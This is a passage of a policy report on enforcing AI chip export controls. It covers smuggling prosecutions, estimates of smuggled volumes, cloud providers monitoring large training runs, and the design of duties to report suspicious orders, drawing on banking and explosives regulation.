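Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an earlier internal review also found no evidence of diversion. A board member examined 11 export transactions in 2024, while the alleged scheme was under way. If one transaction in 20 had involved the front company, a random sample of 11 would have had a 57% chance of including none of them. Even if the sample had included one, the board member might have seen only convincing false documents.

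Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, recounts that Liaw resigned from all his positions in 2018 after an internal investigation connected with the company's accounting. He returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. This history was a reason for the board to prevent him from influencing compliance decisions about his own customers, although it had nothing to do with exports and its importance is easy to overstate in hindsight.

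#### The defendants in December 2026

Sun is the only one of the three who has been convicted. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea doesn't prove the allegations against the other two.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro. Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The most serious charge against them carries up to 20 years in prison.

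Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme. The company disciplined sales, technical support and business development staff and dismissed some of them. It also reported no finding that it had "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties. That wording does not cover sales through front companies, which are set up to make sales indirect and hide the real customer.

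Other investigations continue. Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July 2026. On 13 November, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the company had cooperated only to a limited extent with the ministry's inquiry, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro says it has been responsive.

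### Other recent cases

The nine people Taiwan charged in August 2026 allegedly smuggled far less, 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. Tom's Hardware identifies the chips as B300s. At eight per server, that would be 592 chips, or about 32 million TPP, more than twice the US threshold for data centres. Even if the Nvidia employee among the defendants had helped the buyer pass the customer check, a location check might still have worked, because the B300 is a Blackwell chip.

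On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. Rajaraman and colleagues summarise the indictment, which alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. Prosecutors are accusing the seller, and a customer check can't work if the company responsible for it is part of the scheme. Some of the servers contained RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards, which Nvidia also sells to gamers, so a registry limited to data centre chips would miss them.

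The charges in Taiwan and against Earthmade's owner are allegations.

In another US case, a check before the sale meant that nobody had to trace the servers afterwards. A man allegedly ordered servers in October 2023 for a company in Thailand. The following February, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the designer of the chips for 600 of those servers tried to verify the Thai end user but could not, and the sale fell through. In April the man tried to order 500 more in the name of a second Thai company and signed an end-user certificate, but that deal also failed. The chip designer had asked who the end user was even though it was two steps from the customer.

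### How many chips are smuggled

Researchers have tried several ways of estimating the total. The most recent estimates that cover the whole trade run to the end of 2025.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up alleged cases (Epoch AI) | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Leaves out undetected cases and includes unproven ones |
| Allowing for undetected cases (Epoch AI) | About 3% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025 (median) | Depends on a guess about the share detected |
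| Comparing Malaysian and Chinese trade records (Epoch AI) | More than $3 billion in 2024–25 | Covers one route, and the gap may have other causes |
| Counting shipments whose records name the chips (C4ADS) | $13.4 million in 2023–25 | Leaves out goods with vague or false descriptions |
| Reported sales, cited by Rajaraman and colleagues | $1 billion in the three months to July 2025 | Covers a short and perhaps unusual period |

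The results overlap, so nobody should add them together. The Super Micro servers, for instance, could appear in several rows.

At $31,000 to $49,000 a chip, $1 billion in three months is about 20,000 to 32,000 chips, or 80,000 to 130,000 a year if that pace continued. The Malaysian gap is equivalent to 30,000 to 50,000 chips a year on one route. Smuggled chips often cost more than legal ones, which would lower these estimates. Epoch AI's count of alleged cases has averaged about 100,000 H100-equivalents a year since the controls began. All the methods except the C4ADS count, which is a minimum by design, suggest that smugglers move at least tens of thousands of chips a year.

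The upper end is far less certain. Epoch AI assumed a detection rate of 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Dividing 300,000 by that rate gives 1.2 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 3 million. This calculation is cruder than Epoch AI's own estimate and treats every allegation as true, but it shows how much the total depends on the detection rate.

### Why court cases don't reveal the detection rate

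Prosecutions show how many smuggling schemes investigators caught, but the detection rate also depends on how many they missed. Ten cases could be half of 20 schemes or 5% of 200. If the number of cases doubles, smuggling may have grown, or the government may have hired more investigators.

The schemes that reach court are also probably not typical. US prosecutors can more easily bring a case when the goods, payments or suspects pass through the United States, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. They may never hear of a sale between two resellers in Asia. Careless smugglers are presumably easier to catch than careful ones. A single case can distort the total, since the Super Micro sales were worth more than 60 times as much as the Taiwanese shipments.

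Charges also come late. Prosecutors filed the Super Micro indictment 29 months after the alleged scheme began. In a Los Angeles case from August 2025, the alleged exports had begun in October 2022. A low number of cases for 2026 would therefore be a poor measure of how much smuggling took place that year.

Investigators could estimate how many diversions they miss by comparing two separate sources. Suppose they find 40 diversions through trade data and 30 through informants, with ten on both lists. The informants have identified a quarter of the cases found in the trade data. If they have also identified a quarter of all diversions, the total is 120, and investigators have missed 60. However, large or careless schemes are more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low.

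Recalling a random sample of chips would give a more direct measure. If BIS recalled 1,000 chips chosen at random from a complete registry and the owners couldn't produce 30 of them, it could estimate that about 3% of registered chips were missing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. After subtracting chips that had failed or been scrapped, BIS could compare the remainder with the number investigators had already traced. The estimate would still exclude chips that an unregistered seller had handled from the start.

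## Monitoring rented computing power in the cloud

A location check can't catch a tenant who rents chips that never leave their declared data centre. The compute provider is much better placed to notice such a tenant because it supplies the computing power hour by hour, and it can cut the tenant off at any time.

### What a provider records and what it doesn't see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts providers' data into five groups, based on six interviews with large and small providers and published privacy policies.

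| Group | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, bank card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips reserved, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power drawn, network traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
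| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most reliable evidence of how much computing power a customer uses, because the provider allocates the chips itself. They don't show what runs on those chips, since customers expect privacy. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

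A cloud provider can determine that 5,000 chips ran at a steady load for 60 days, exchanged data in the regular patterns of large-scale training and sent little to the internet, but it can't tell from this whether the model being trained will predict share prices or design proteins.

Invoices alone can help a provider rule out large training runs because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a customer's total computing use is an upper limit on any single job. A customer that has used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all can't have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model with that provider. This check would clear nearly every customer without anyone examining what the chips were doing.

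### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to vet their largest customers. They suggested starting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Many of the identity checks would be the same as for a hardware buyer, but a provider would also keep monitoring the customer after the contract began. It might find a customer training a model after saying it would only run one, or asking for far more computing power than the leading models of the day needed.

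Because a customer's computing total grows with use, Egan and Heim proposed warnings at set fractions of the threshold, such as 50% and 80%. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end that customer's access. They expected the warnings to affect few companies, since most customers would stay far below the threshold or plan from the start to exceed it. Orders large enough to exceed the threshold usually went through a sales team, so the provider could ask questions before any computing took place.

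That expectation is probably out of date. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP today, a growing company could reach it over a year or two without placing an order that looked unusual.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues set out four roles for cloud providers. A provider would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told it, and enforce the rules by slowing, pausing or ending customers' access. To verify what a large customer was doing, the provider would ask for a declaration of purpose, run an automated classifier on the usage data, and follow up if the classifier's result was uncertain or contradicted the declaration.

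### What governments have adopted

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 came closest to these ideas. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the rule would have required providers to report how much computing power a foreign customer expected to use for a large training run, the run's start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. Allison and Triolo noted that providers would probably have to rely on customers for much of this information. The government could then have made a provider close the account of any customer the government considered a cyber threat. Commerce had not finalised the rule by January 2025.

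Later rules require identity checks for some customers. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers in China to vet their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also identify intended remote users in certain countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The November 2026 rule extended customer checks to foreign data centres through the licence requirement for serving companies from restricted countries.

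Neither rule requires providers to add up a tenant's FLOP or report a large training run. The November rule's exception for recommender systems comes closest to monitoring use, because anyone relying on the exception has to know what the tenant's software does. Otherwise the rule limits capacity, which is easier to check than total computation. When a provider signs a contract for 350 B200s, it knows that they exceed 12,000,000 TPP, but it learns the total FLOP only as the tenant uses them.

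The lack of usage monitoring isn't mainly a technical problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates providers' billing records as ready to use for governance now, along with classifiers for customers who aren't trying to disguise their work. It rates know-your-customer (KYC) checks on cloud customers as a little further off, because providers would have to coordinate them.

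### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for catching customers who split a training run. It first classifies each job by comparing three measurements with fixed limits:

- **Total computation.** The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that would trigger legal duties, so that the method also catches fairly small pieces of a large run.
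- **Speed.** The limit is low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years.
- **Bandwidth between machines.** The limit reflects the fast links that large-scale training needs.

A job counts as training if it reaches all three limits or if the customer declares it to be training. Otherwise, it counts as potentially training if it reaches one or two limits, and is cleared if it reaches none. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help the customer much, because extra activity can't reduce the computation, speed and bandwidth that training needs.

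The method then adds up each customer's training and potential training jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, since those may be training one model together. If the combined computation or speed reaches its limit, someone inspects the customer.

#### A worked example

Suppose a customer runs five jobs on B200s, one after another, using three providers. The FLOP figures assume 40% utilisation.

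| Job | Account | B200s | Days | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider A, parent company | 8,000 | 40 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | Provider B, parent company | 6,000 | 50 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | Provider A, subsidiary | 10,000 | 30 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | Provider C, parent company | 8,000 | 40 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | Provider B, subsidiary | 7,000 | 40 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

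Every job is well below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if provider A knows that its two accounts have the same owner, it would count only 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP between them. Provider B has supplied 4.5 × 10²⁵ and provider C 2.5 × 10²⁵, so a warning set at half the threshold would not have gone off at any of them.

A regulator with all five reports would see the total pass 10²⁶ on the seventh day of the last job. It could act sooner, because the method also counts submitted jobs that have not yet started.

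The same total could come from one model, passed half-trained from one provider to the next, or from five separate models. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as the final training run, because developers experiment and start again. An honest company whose final run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore use more than 10²⁶ in all. An inspector would need the customer's own records to tell these cases apart.

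The speed limit would cause far more false alarms. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 1,200 B200s at 40% utilisation. Under the method Seferis and Fist describe, exceeding the speed limit is enough to trigger an inspection, so the first job in the table would trigger one by itself. So would any startup spending $2 million to $3 million a month on rented B200s. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect very few companies to be involved. A regulator could instead inspect only customers who exceed both limits, which would still catch the five jobs and spare most startups.

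### The method's assumptions and the market of 2026

Seferis and Fist argue for their method by working through the ways a customer might split or disguise a run. They have not tried it on a provider's records, so nobody knows how many customers it would flag or miss. They note that the public data on cloud workloads doesn't represent frontier training. Their case rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
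2. Providers can measure each job without seeing its contents.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body.
5. Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

Whether the first assumption holds depends on the size of the run. Training at the scale of GPT-6 Astra, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would take 143,000 B200s for 90 days, and few companies could rent out that many. Many more could rent out enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 86 days.

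The assumption is weakest for the pieces of a split run, which the method has to find. Two GB200 racks could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and a great many companies can rent out two racks. Nvidia's fast-growing sales to smaller cloud providers suggest that the number of possible hosts has risen since Seferis and Fist developed the method. They say the exact number of providers isn't important, which is true if every provider reports, but each additional provider makes that harder to achieve.

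The largest gap is the lack of shared reports, which no US rule requires. Without them, the five jobs in the example would look like ordinary business to all three providers. BIS could find a shared tenant in suppliers' records of data centres' customer checks only if it asked for both sets. Competing providers may also be reluctant to share information about their customers.

The other assumptions hold in part. Providers have the measurements, but the law requires only some of them to check who owns their customers. Some leading developers also run their own data centres, so the company keeping the records would be the one under inspection. To address this, Heim and colleagues propose applying the same duties to a company's internal use of computing power.

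It is reasonable to assume that developers competing at the frontier are in a hurry, because the frontier moves a long way in three years. Monitoring that relies on this assumption gives less protection against a model that would be dangerous whenever it appeared. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, so a patient developer could stay under the limits by waiting.

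Training spread over many small sites weakens detection, especially if the sites need to exchange little data.

### Telling training from other work

A company that serves a popular chatbot may rent thousands of closely linked chips for months. Its work could look like training to a provider that considered only computation, speed and bandwidth. If the provider could use its machine records to distinguish serving from training, it could clear many honest customers without an inspection.

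In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested whether Nvidia chips' built-in readings are enough to detect hidden machine-learning training. They recorded nine signals once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the customer's work.

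Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. The jobs included training, running trained models, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In about half of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training as another kind of job. They then built a classifier of 400 decision trees, each of which used patterns in the readings to vote on whether a job was training.

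Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second samples as training or other work. It recognised 98.9% of training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. When the researchers left one chip model out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that chip, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised jobs. A provider could therefore probably use it on a new Nvidia chip without retraining it.

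Training stands out partly because it takes more energy than just processing the same text. To learn from a piece of text, a model has to process it and then calculate how to adjust its internal numbers. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training uses roughly three times as much energy in total. A customer can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

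The classifier did worse on disguised training of a kind it hadn't seen before. In the hardest tests, where the person disguising the job knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it recognised between 43% and 87% of disguised jobs. That still seems useful for monitoring a run that lasts for months, since the customer would have to keep up the disguise throughout.

Other limits matter more for frontier training:

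- The tests used single machines with up to eight chips, whereas a frontier run connects thousands of machines.
- The largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns), and many leading models are much larger.
- They tested only Nvidia chips, although Google, Amazon and others train on their own designs.
- They left out some common commercial work, including serving a model to many users at once.
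- They assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings.

The gap in commercial work is the most serious for a cloud provider, which would need to distinguish serving a model to many users from training one. The assumption about tampering is easier to accept when the provider controls the machine and the tenant controls only its own software. If the data centre's owner is suspected, the chips would need secure hardware to protect the readings. An electricity meter offers a partial check on those readings. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that power measured at the wall broadly followed the chip's own readings.

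At a false-alarm rate of 3.1% per 30-second sample, a chip that never trained anything would set off about 90 alarms a day. A provider should therefore judge a job on hours or days of readings. That would remove scattered errors, but it would not help with a legitimate job that always resembles training. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to the government. The classifier seems best suited to helping providers decide which customers to ask for an explanation.

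### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose having providers report each large customer's total computation to BIS or an accredited auditor. The provider would gather its allocation logs and bills, convert each job into FLOP with the usual formula, and add up the results. It would then check the total against the chip-hours it had billed. Providers would report twice a year, and the reports could cover only customers in high-risk countries who exceed a set number of chip-hours per quarter.

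Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as medium and describe them as novel and relatively invasive. The audits would be most useful if BIS capped the total computation that foreign providers could supply to some customers, which it doesn't do now. For the November rule, an auditor would instead check the largest capacity that companies from restricted countries could use at any one time, and should be able to do so from the same logs.

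The results would depend partly on utilisation, which a provider may have to assume if it hasn't measured it. The five jobs in the earlier example total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation but 3.0 × 10²⁶ at full utilisation, so BIS would need to set one default for all providers.

A 90-day run could also finish before the provider reported it. A customer's total must carry over from one report to the next. Otherwise, if a reporting period ended on day 100 of the example, BIS would combine all three providers' figures and get 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the first set of reports and 6.2 × 10²⁵ from the second, both below 10²⁶.

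An auditor would also need to check whether the provider has listed all its customers, because comparing jobs with bills won't reveal a tenant who appears in neither. The auditor could start from the number of chips the provider owns. A provider with 10,000 chips must account for 43.8 million chip-hours every half-year, and any hours it hasn't billed should be idle time, repairs or its own use. Power records could show whether chips the provider described as idle were running.

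### What INF Tech's provider could have known

A provider can learn a lot about a tenant without seeing its code, as the Indonesian rental to INF Tech of Shanghai shows. INF Tech remotely used about 2,300 Blackwell chips to train AI systems for finance and science, according to Tan, who cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025. The rental was legal at the time.

The provider knew that its tenant was INF Tech, and a basic ownership check should have shown that the company's headquarters were in China. The contract gave the number of chips. If they performed like B200s at 40% utilisation, they could do 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is above the EU's threshold. That seems a lot for a specialised financial model, so the provider had good reason to ask what INF Tech planned to train.

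Once the work began, the provider could have used the chips' activity to distinguish training from other work, and network records to see how much data went to and from China. It could not have seen whether the data was share prices, protein structures or something with a military use. It also could not have controlled what INF Tech did with a finished model after downloading it.

INF Tech would have needed about 18 months of continuous use to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a scheme with that threshold, the 50% warning would have come after about nine months and the 80% warning after 15. The November 2026 rule would apply as soon as the provider gave INF Tech access. A capacity limit is therefore much better for early notice of a medium-sized rental to a restricted company, while counting FLOP is more useful for finding a large training run by a customer of any nationality.

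Tan mentions the argument that rentals of this size are not worrying because 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. OpenAI used more than 40 times as many for Astra. The argument is weaker for the market as a whole, because Tencent's Japanese contract covers more than six times as many chips as INF Tech had.

### Privacy and sovereignty

Customers have reason to object to monitoring, because their training data and methods are valuable and some cloud companies develop competing models. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only billing information, such as the type of chip and the hours used, and applies only to the few customers near the threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest that shared reports could identify customers by code instead of by name.

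These replies work well for billing records but less well for detailed readings from the chips. Rahman and Tajdari say their signals preserve privacy because the signals contain no code, data or model. However, they cite a 2022 study in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. One reading a second is probably too coarse for that, but it could still show when a rival began a large training run, which is commercially useful. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping the readings away from its own AI developers and passing on only the classifier's result.

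Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove a fact about its work, such as the size of a training run, without revealing anything else. Seferis and Fist relay an estimate that building this into chips and servers would take two to four years.

Foreign governments object to US authorities collecting information about companies in their countries. Allison and Triolo cite a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the 2024 proposal threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. US cloud companies would confirm only that a developer had filed its notice. This would answer much of the objection, but it depends on governments trusting one another's reports, and China would be hard to include.

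Tan expects similar resistance in Southeast Asia, where checks imposed by Washington would cost data centres revenue and might push some towards Chinese chips. A shortage of Chinese chips for export limits that risk for now. Tan also notes that rentals from US providers may let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, an advantage a ban would remove. Egan and Heim likewise preferred monitoring to a blanket ban. A provider can withdraw access if a customer becomes a concern, which isn't possible with a chip that has already been exported.

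To limit the cost, Tan suggests applying strict customer checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing tenants above a compute threshold, and reviewing licences only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. The November rule covers much smaller rentals, since its threshold is about a fortieth of the capacity needed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That threshold makes sense for denying computing power to particular companies, but a scheme meant only to find frontier training could exempt most of the customers the rule covers.

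## Resolving a warning sign, refusing an order and reporting it

Once a red flag comes up, a seller can no longer take the customer's word. BIS expects the seller to inquire, reassess everything it knows and go ahead only if the answers explain the flag. Otherwise the seller should drop the deal, or send BIS the relevant information and wait. BIS largely lets the company decide who reviews the flag and what counts as an explanation.

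### From a flag to a decision

A seller could handle a flagged order in six steps:

1. Put a hold on the order that the sales team can't lift, and extend it to the customer's other orders, spare parts and software downloads.
2. Ask specific questions. "Do you have enough power?" invites a yes. "Which building will the racks go into, and how many kilowatts has the landlord reserved for you?" produces an answer that the seller can check.
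3. Ask colleagues in finance, engineering and support what they know about the customer.
4. Compare the answers with records that the customer doesn't control.
5. Have someone outside the sales team decide, and record the flag, the evidence and the reasons before anything ships.
6. Ship the order, refuse it, apply for a licence or tell the authorities.

The fourth step is where a seller can most easily fool itself, because a reassuring answer feels like a resolved flag.

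| Red flag | Answer that leaves it open | Answer that would normally resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The site lacks enough power | The customer promises that more is coming | The grid operator confirms a reserved supply and a date |
| The buyer is a reseller and the user is unknown | The buyer mentions "regional enterprises" | A named user confirms the order on a phone number the seller found independently |
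| A data centre won't identify its tenants | It signs an assurance that none is Chinese | It supplies a list of tenants and their parents, which the seller checks against registries and contracts |
| The order is five times what past purchases suggest | The customer says business is growing | A new tenant and a lender each confirm their contracts |
| A new customer shares managers with a company on the Entity List | The customer denies any link | Independent records show separate owners, money and premises |

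Most of the answers in the last column come from someone other than the buyer. A tenant or lender can still lie, but the smuggler then has to find a second party willing to take that risk. BIS warns that a customer's refusal to answer or to sign a requested statement may also be a red flag.

### Why ignoring a flag creates liability

Many US export restrictions apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited user or use, which includes being aware that such a user or use is highly probable. Under the definition BIS quoted in a 2004 notice, the authorities can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts.

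The definition does not say what percentage counts as a "high probability", but the 7% chance of diversion for an order flagged for its size, in the earlier example of 10,000 orders, is well short of one. But Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that an ignored flag may be evidence that the seller had "reason to know" of a violation. A seller that questioned the customer, checked the answer and kept a record has evidence that it had no such reason, even if the customer lied.

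BIS would usually treat a policy of self-blinding as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. It may also regard a company as having blinded itself if employees have no clear way to pass what they know to a senior official who can evaluate it.

Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip-design tools, found out how far this reasoning goes. In July 2025 it pleaded guilty and settled with BIS, at a total cost of $140 million. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025) sets out the facts. The US government had put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015, but the company went on supplying it through a buyer called Central South CAD Center. Employees in several departments each had part of the evidence:

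- Sales staff sent invitations to the buyer's employees at university email addresses.
- Technical staff installed hardware at the university's sites.
- Finance staff could find no website or credit history for the buyer.
- The buyer's address closely matched one on the university's campus.

The authorities didn't allege that the company's only export control officer knew any of this. They attributed the employees' combined knowledge to the company.

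In January 2019 Cadence asked the buyer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, and it obtained a similar confirmation from Phytium, the company that took over the buyer's contracts. Neither document reduced the penalty, since both came from the parties under suspicion. Transferring the buyer's hardware and software to Phytium added violations. Several other customers kept downloading controlled software after BIS listed them, because Cadence's systems didn't cut them off.

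A server builder could easily make the same mistakes. A support engineer who takes a call from a technician in Shenzhen about a server that is supposed to be in Malaysia may have the best evidence in the company, but the compliance team will never hear of it unless somebody asks. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expects suppliers to question foreign data centres about what the suppliers actually know and about anything that US authorities might later see as a high probability of a violation.

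The seller's duties continue if it discovers a diversion after delivery. US rules forbid it to service, finance or move hardware that it knows was exported illegally. According to Mayer Brown, a party that was not involved in the violation can ask BIS for a waiver.

### Refusing without telling anyone

A seller that can't resolve a flag will usually find it easiest to refuse the order and say nothing. Applying for a licence would tell BIS about the buyer, but it takes time and the sale may fall through anyway. A quiet refusal protects the seller, but the buyer keeps its money, learns which question it failed and can try again under another name, as the man in the Thai case allegedly did.

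A legal duty to report would have to specify which orders it covers. Lawmakers could require a report on every order above a certain size, or only on those the seller finds suspicious.

### What banks' reports show

US banks have worked under both designs for decades. They report every customer whose cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong, and they separately report transactions they suspect involve crime. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

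FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the number of reports and the share of the Internal Revenue Service's new criminal investigations that started with a report. The follow-up rates below come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of banks' 2017 records by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants the rules changed.

| | Threshold reports | Suspicion reports |
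|---|---|---|
| Filed in fiscal 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Share that led investigators to contact the bank | 0.44% (average) | 4% (median) |
| Share of new tax-crime investigations that began with one | About 1% | About 10% |

On these figures, a suspicion report is more than 40 times as likely as a threshold report to start a tax-crime investigation, so the bank's judgement evidently makes a report much more useful to investigators.

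The follow-up rates understate how much investigators use the reports, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. FinCEN gives 464 agencies access to its search tool. FinCEN says that 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 47.6% of those in the FBI's organised-crime drug programme were linked to a report of either kind. A link may mean little more than that a suspect's name came up, so these figures probably overstate the reports' value.

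#### Threshold reports

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that investigators using FinCEN's portal had opened about 5.4% of the 167 million threshold reports filed over ten years. Yet an estimated 91% of the agencies with direct access considered the reports important. They look up individual reports as needed, and nobody can tell in advance which ones those will be. The threshold also pushes criminals into splitting their deposits, and financial institutions report more than 900,000 instances a year.

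The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and removed at least 90% of the reports. GAO also cites an estimate that doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report would have cut threshold reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicion reports by only 21%. A threshold for AI chips would go out of date much faster.

Banks may exempt some low-risk customers from reporting, but GAO found that large banks seldom do so because documenting an exemption costs more than filing the report. A regulator that wants to spare sellers from reporting every delivery to Microsoft or Amazon should publish the list of exempt buyers itself.

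#### Suspicion reports

The banks in the 2017 survey reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicion reports, or one for every 25 alerts. If 4% of the reports drew a follow-up, investigators followed up with the banks on roughly one alert in 600. The banks' money-laundering compliance as a whole employed over 14,000 people and cost about $2.4 billion.

Banks have good reason to report too much. FinCEN can penalise them for failing to file a required report, whereas an unnecessary report takes only staff time. FinCEN's penalties for all violations exceeded $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* describes many reports that cover unusual but lawful conduct and often lack the context that would tie it to a crime. When Treasury officials proposed reforms in April 2026, they said the system too often measures success by the volume of paperwork, according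 to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

FinCEN has estimated that each suspicion report takes 1.98 hours. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) asked it to reconsider that figure, and in SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024), five trade groups say the work takes far longer. Even on FinCEN's estimate, 4.8 million reports take 9.5 million hours, a year's work for nearly 5,000 people.

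Chip sellers would probably report too little at first. A reseller that reports its largest buyer may lose the order to a rival, and the Masters Pharmaceutical case showed that a seller can record its doubts about an order and still not report it.

#### How far the comparison holds for chips

Chip sellers would file far fewer reports than banks do. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for advance notice was equal to 89 B200s, or about $4.4 million of hardware. If all of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 had come from orders of that size, there would have been about 25,000 orders, or 100,000 a year. Many orders are much larger, so the true number would be lower, although several sellers might report the same chips. Even 100,000 is less than 1% of the number of cash reports, so the banks' complaints about volume are a weak argument against threshold reports for chips.

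Some of the companies that would do the reporting are harder to supervise than banks. US regulators examine banks regularly and can put them out of business, but they don't examine a small reseller in Malaysia. BIS can fine the reseller and the Justice Department can seek its owner's extradition, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, but getting its records may require help from the local government. BIS would do better to place the threshold duty on designers, server builders and distributors, and let them require their resellers to pass on buyers' names as a condition of supply.

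### Explosives and nuclear equipment

Since February 2021, EU Regulation 2019/1148 has required businesses and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions involving certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives. They must notify a national contact point within 24 hours of judging a transaction suspicious. The warning signs include a buyer who can't explain the intended use or won't prove who they are. A shop that turns a suspicious buyer away must still report the attempted purchase. The same deadline applies to significant thefts and disappearances of these chemicals.

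A duty to report failed attempts to buy would suit AI chips, but a 24-hour deadline wouldn't. A bomb maker may act within days and often has an address the police can visit, whereas a chip buyer needs weeks or months to build a cluster and is often abroad. A seller also can't trace a chain of owners in a day. A short deadline may even encourage sellers to put off judging a transaction suspicious, because the 24 hours begin only when they do. US banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity, which seems more realistic for a refused chip order. A 24-hour limit makes more sense for servers that have gone missing in transit, because customs officers may still be able to stop them.

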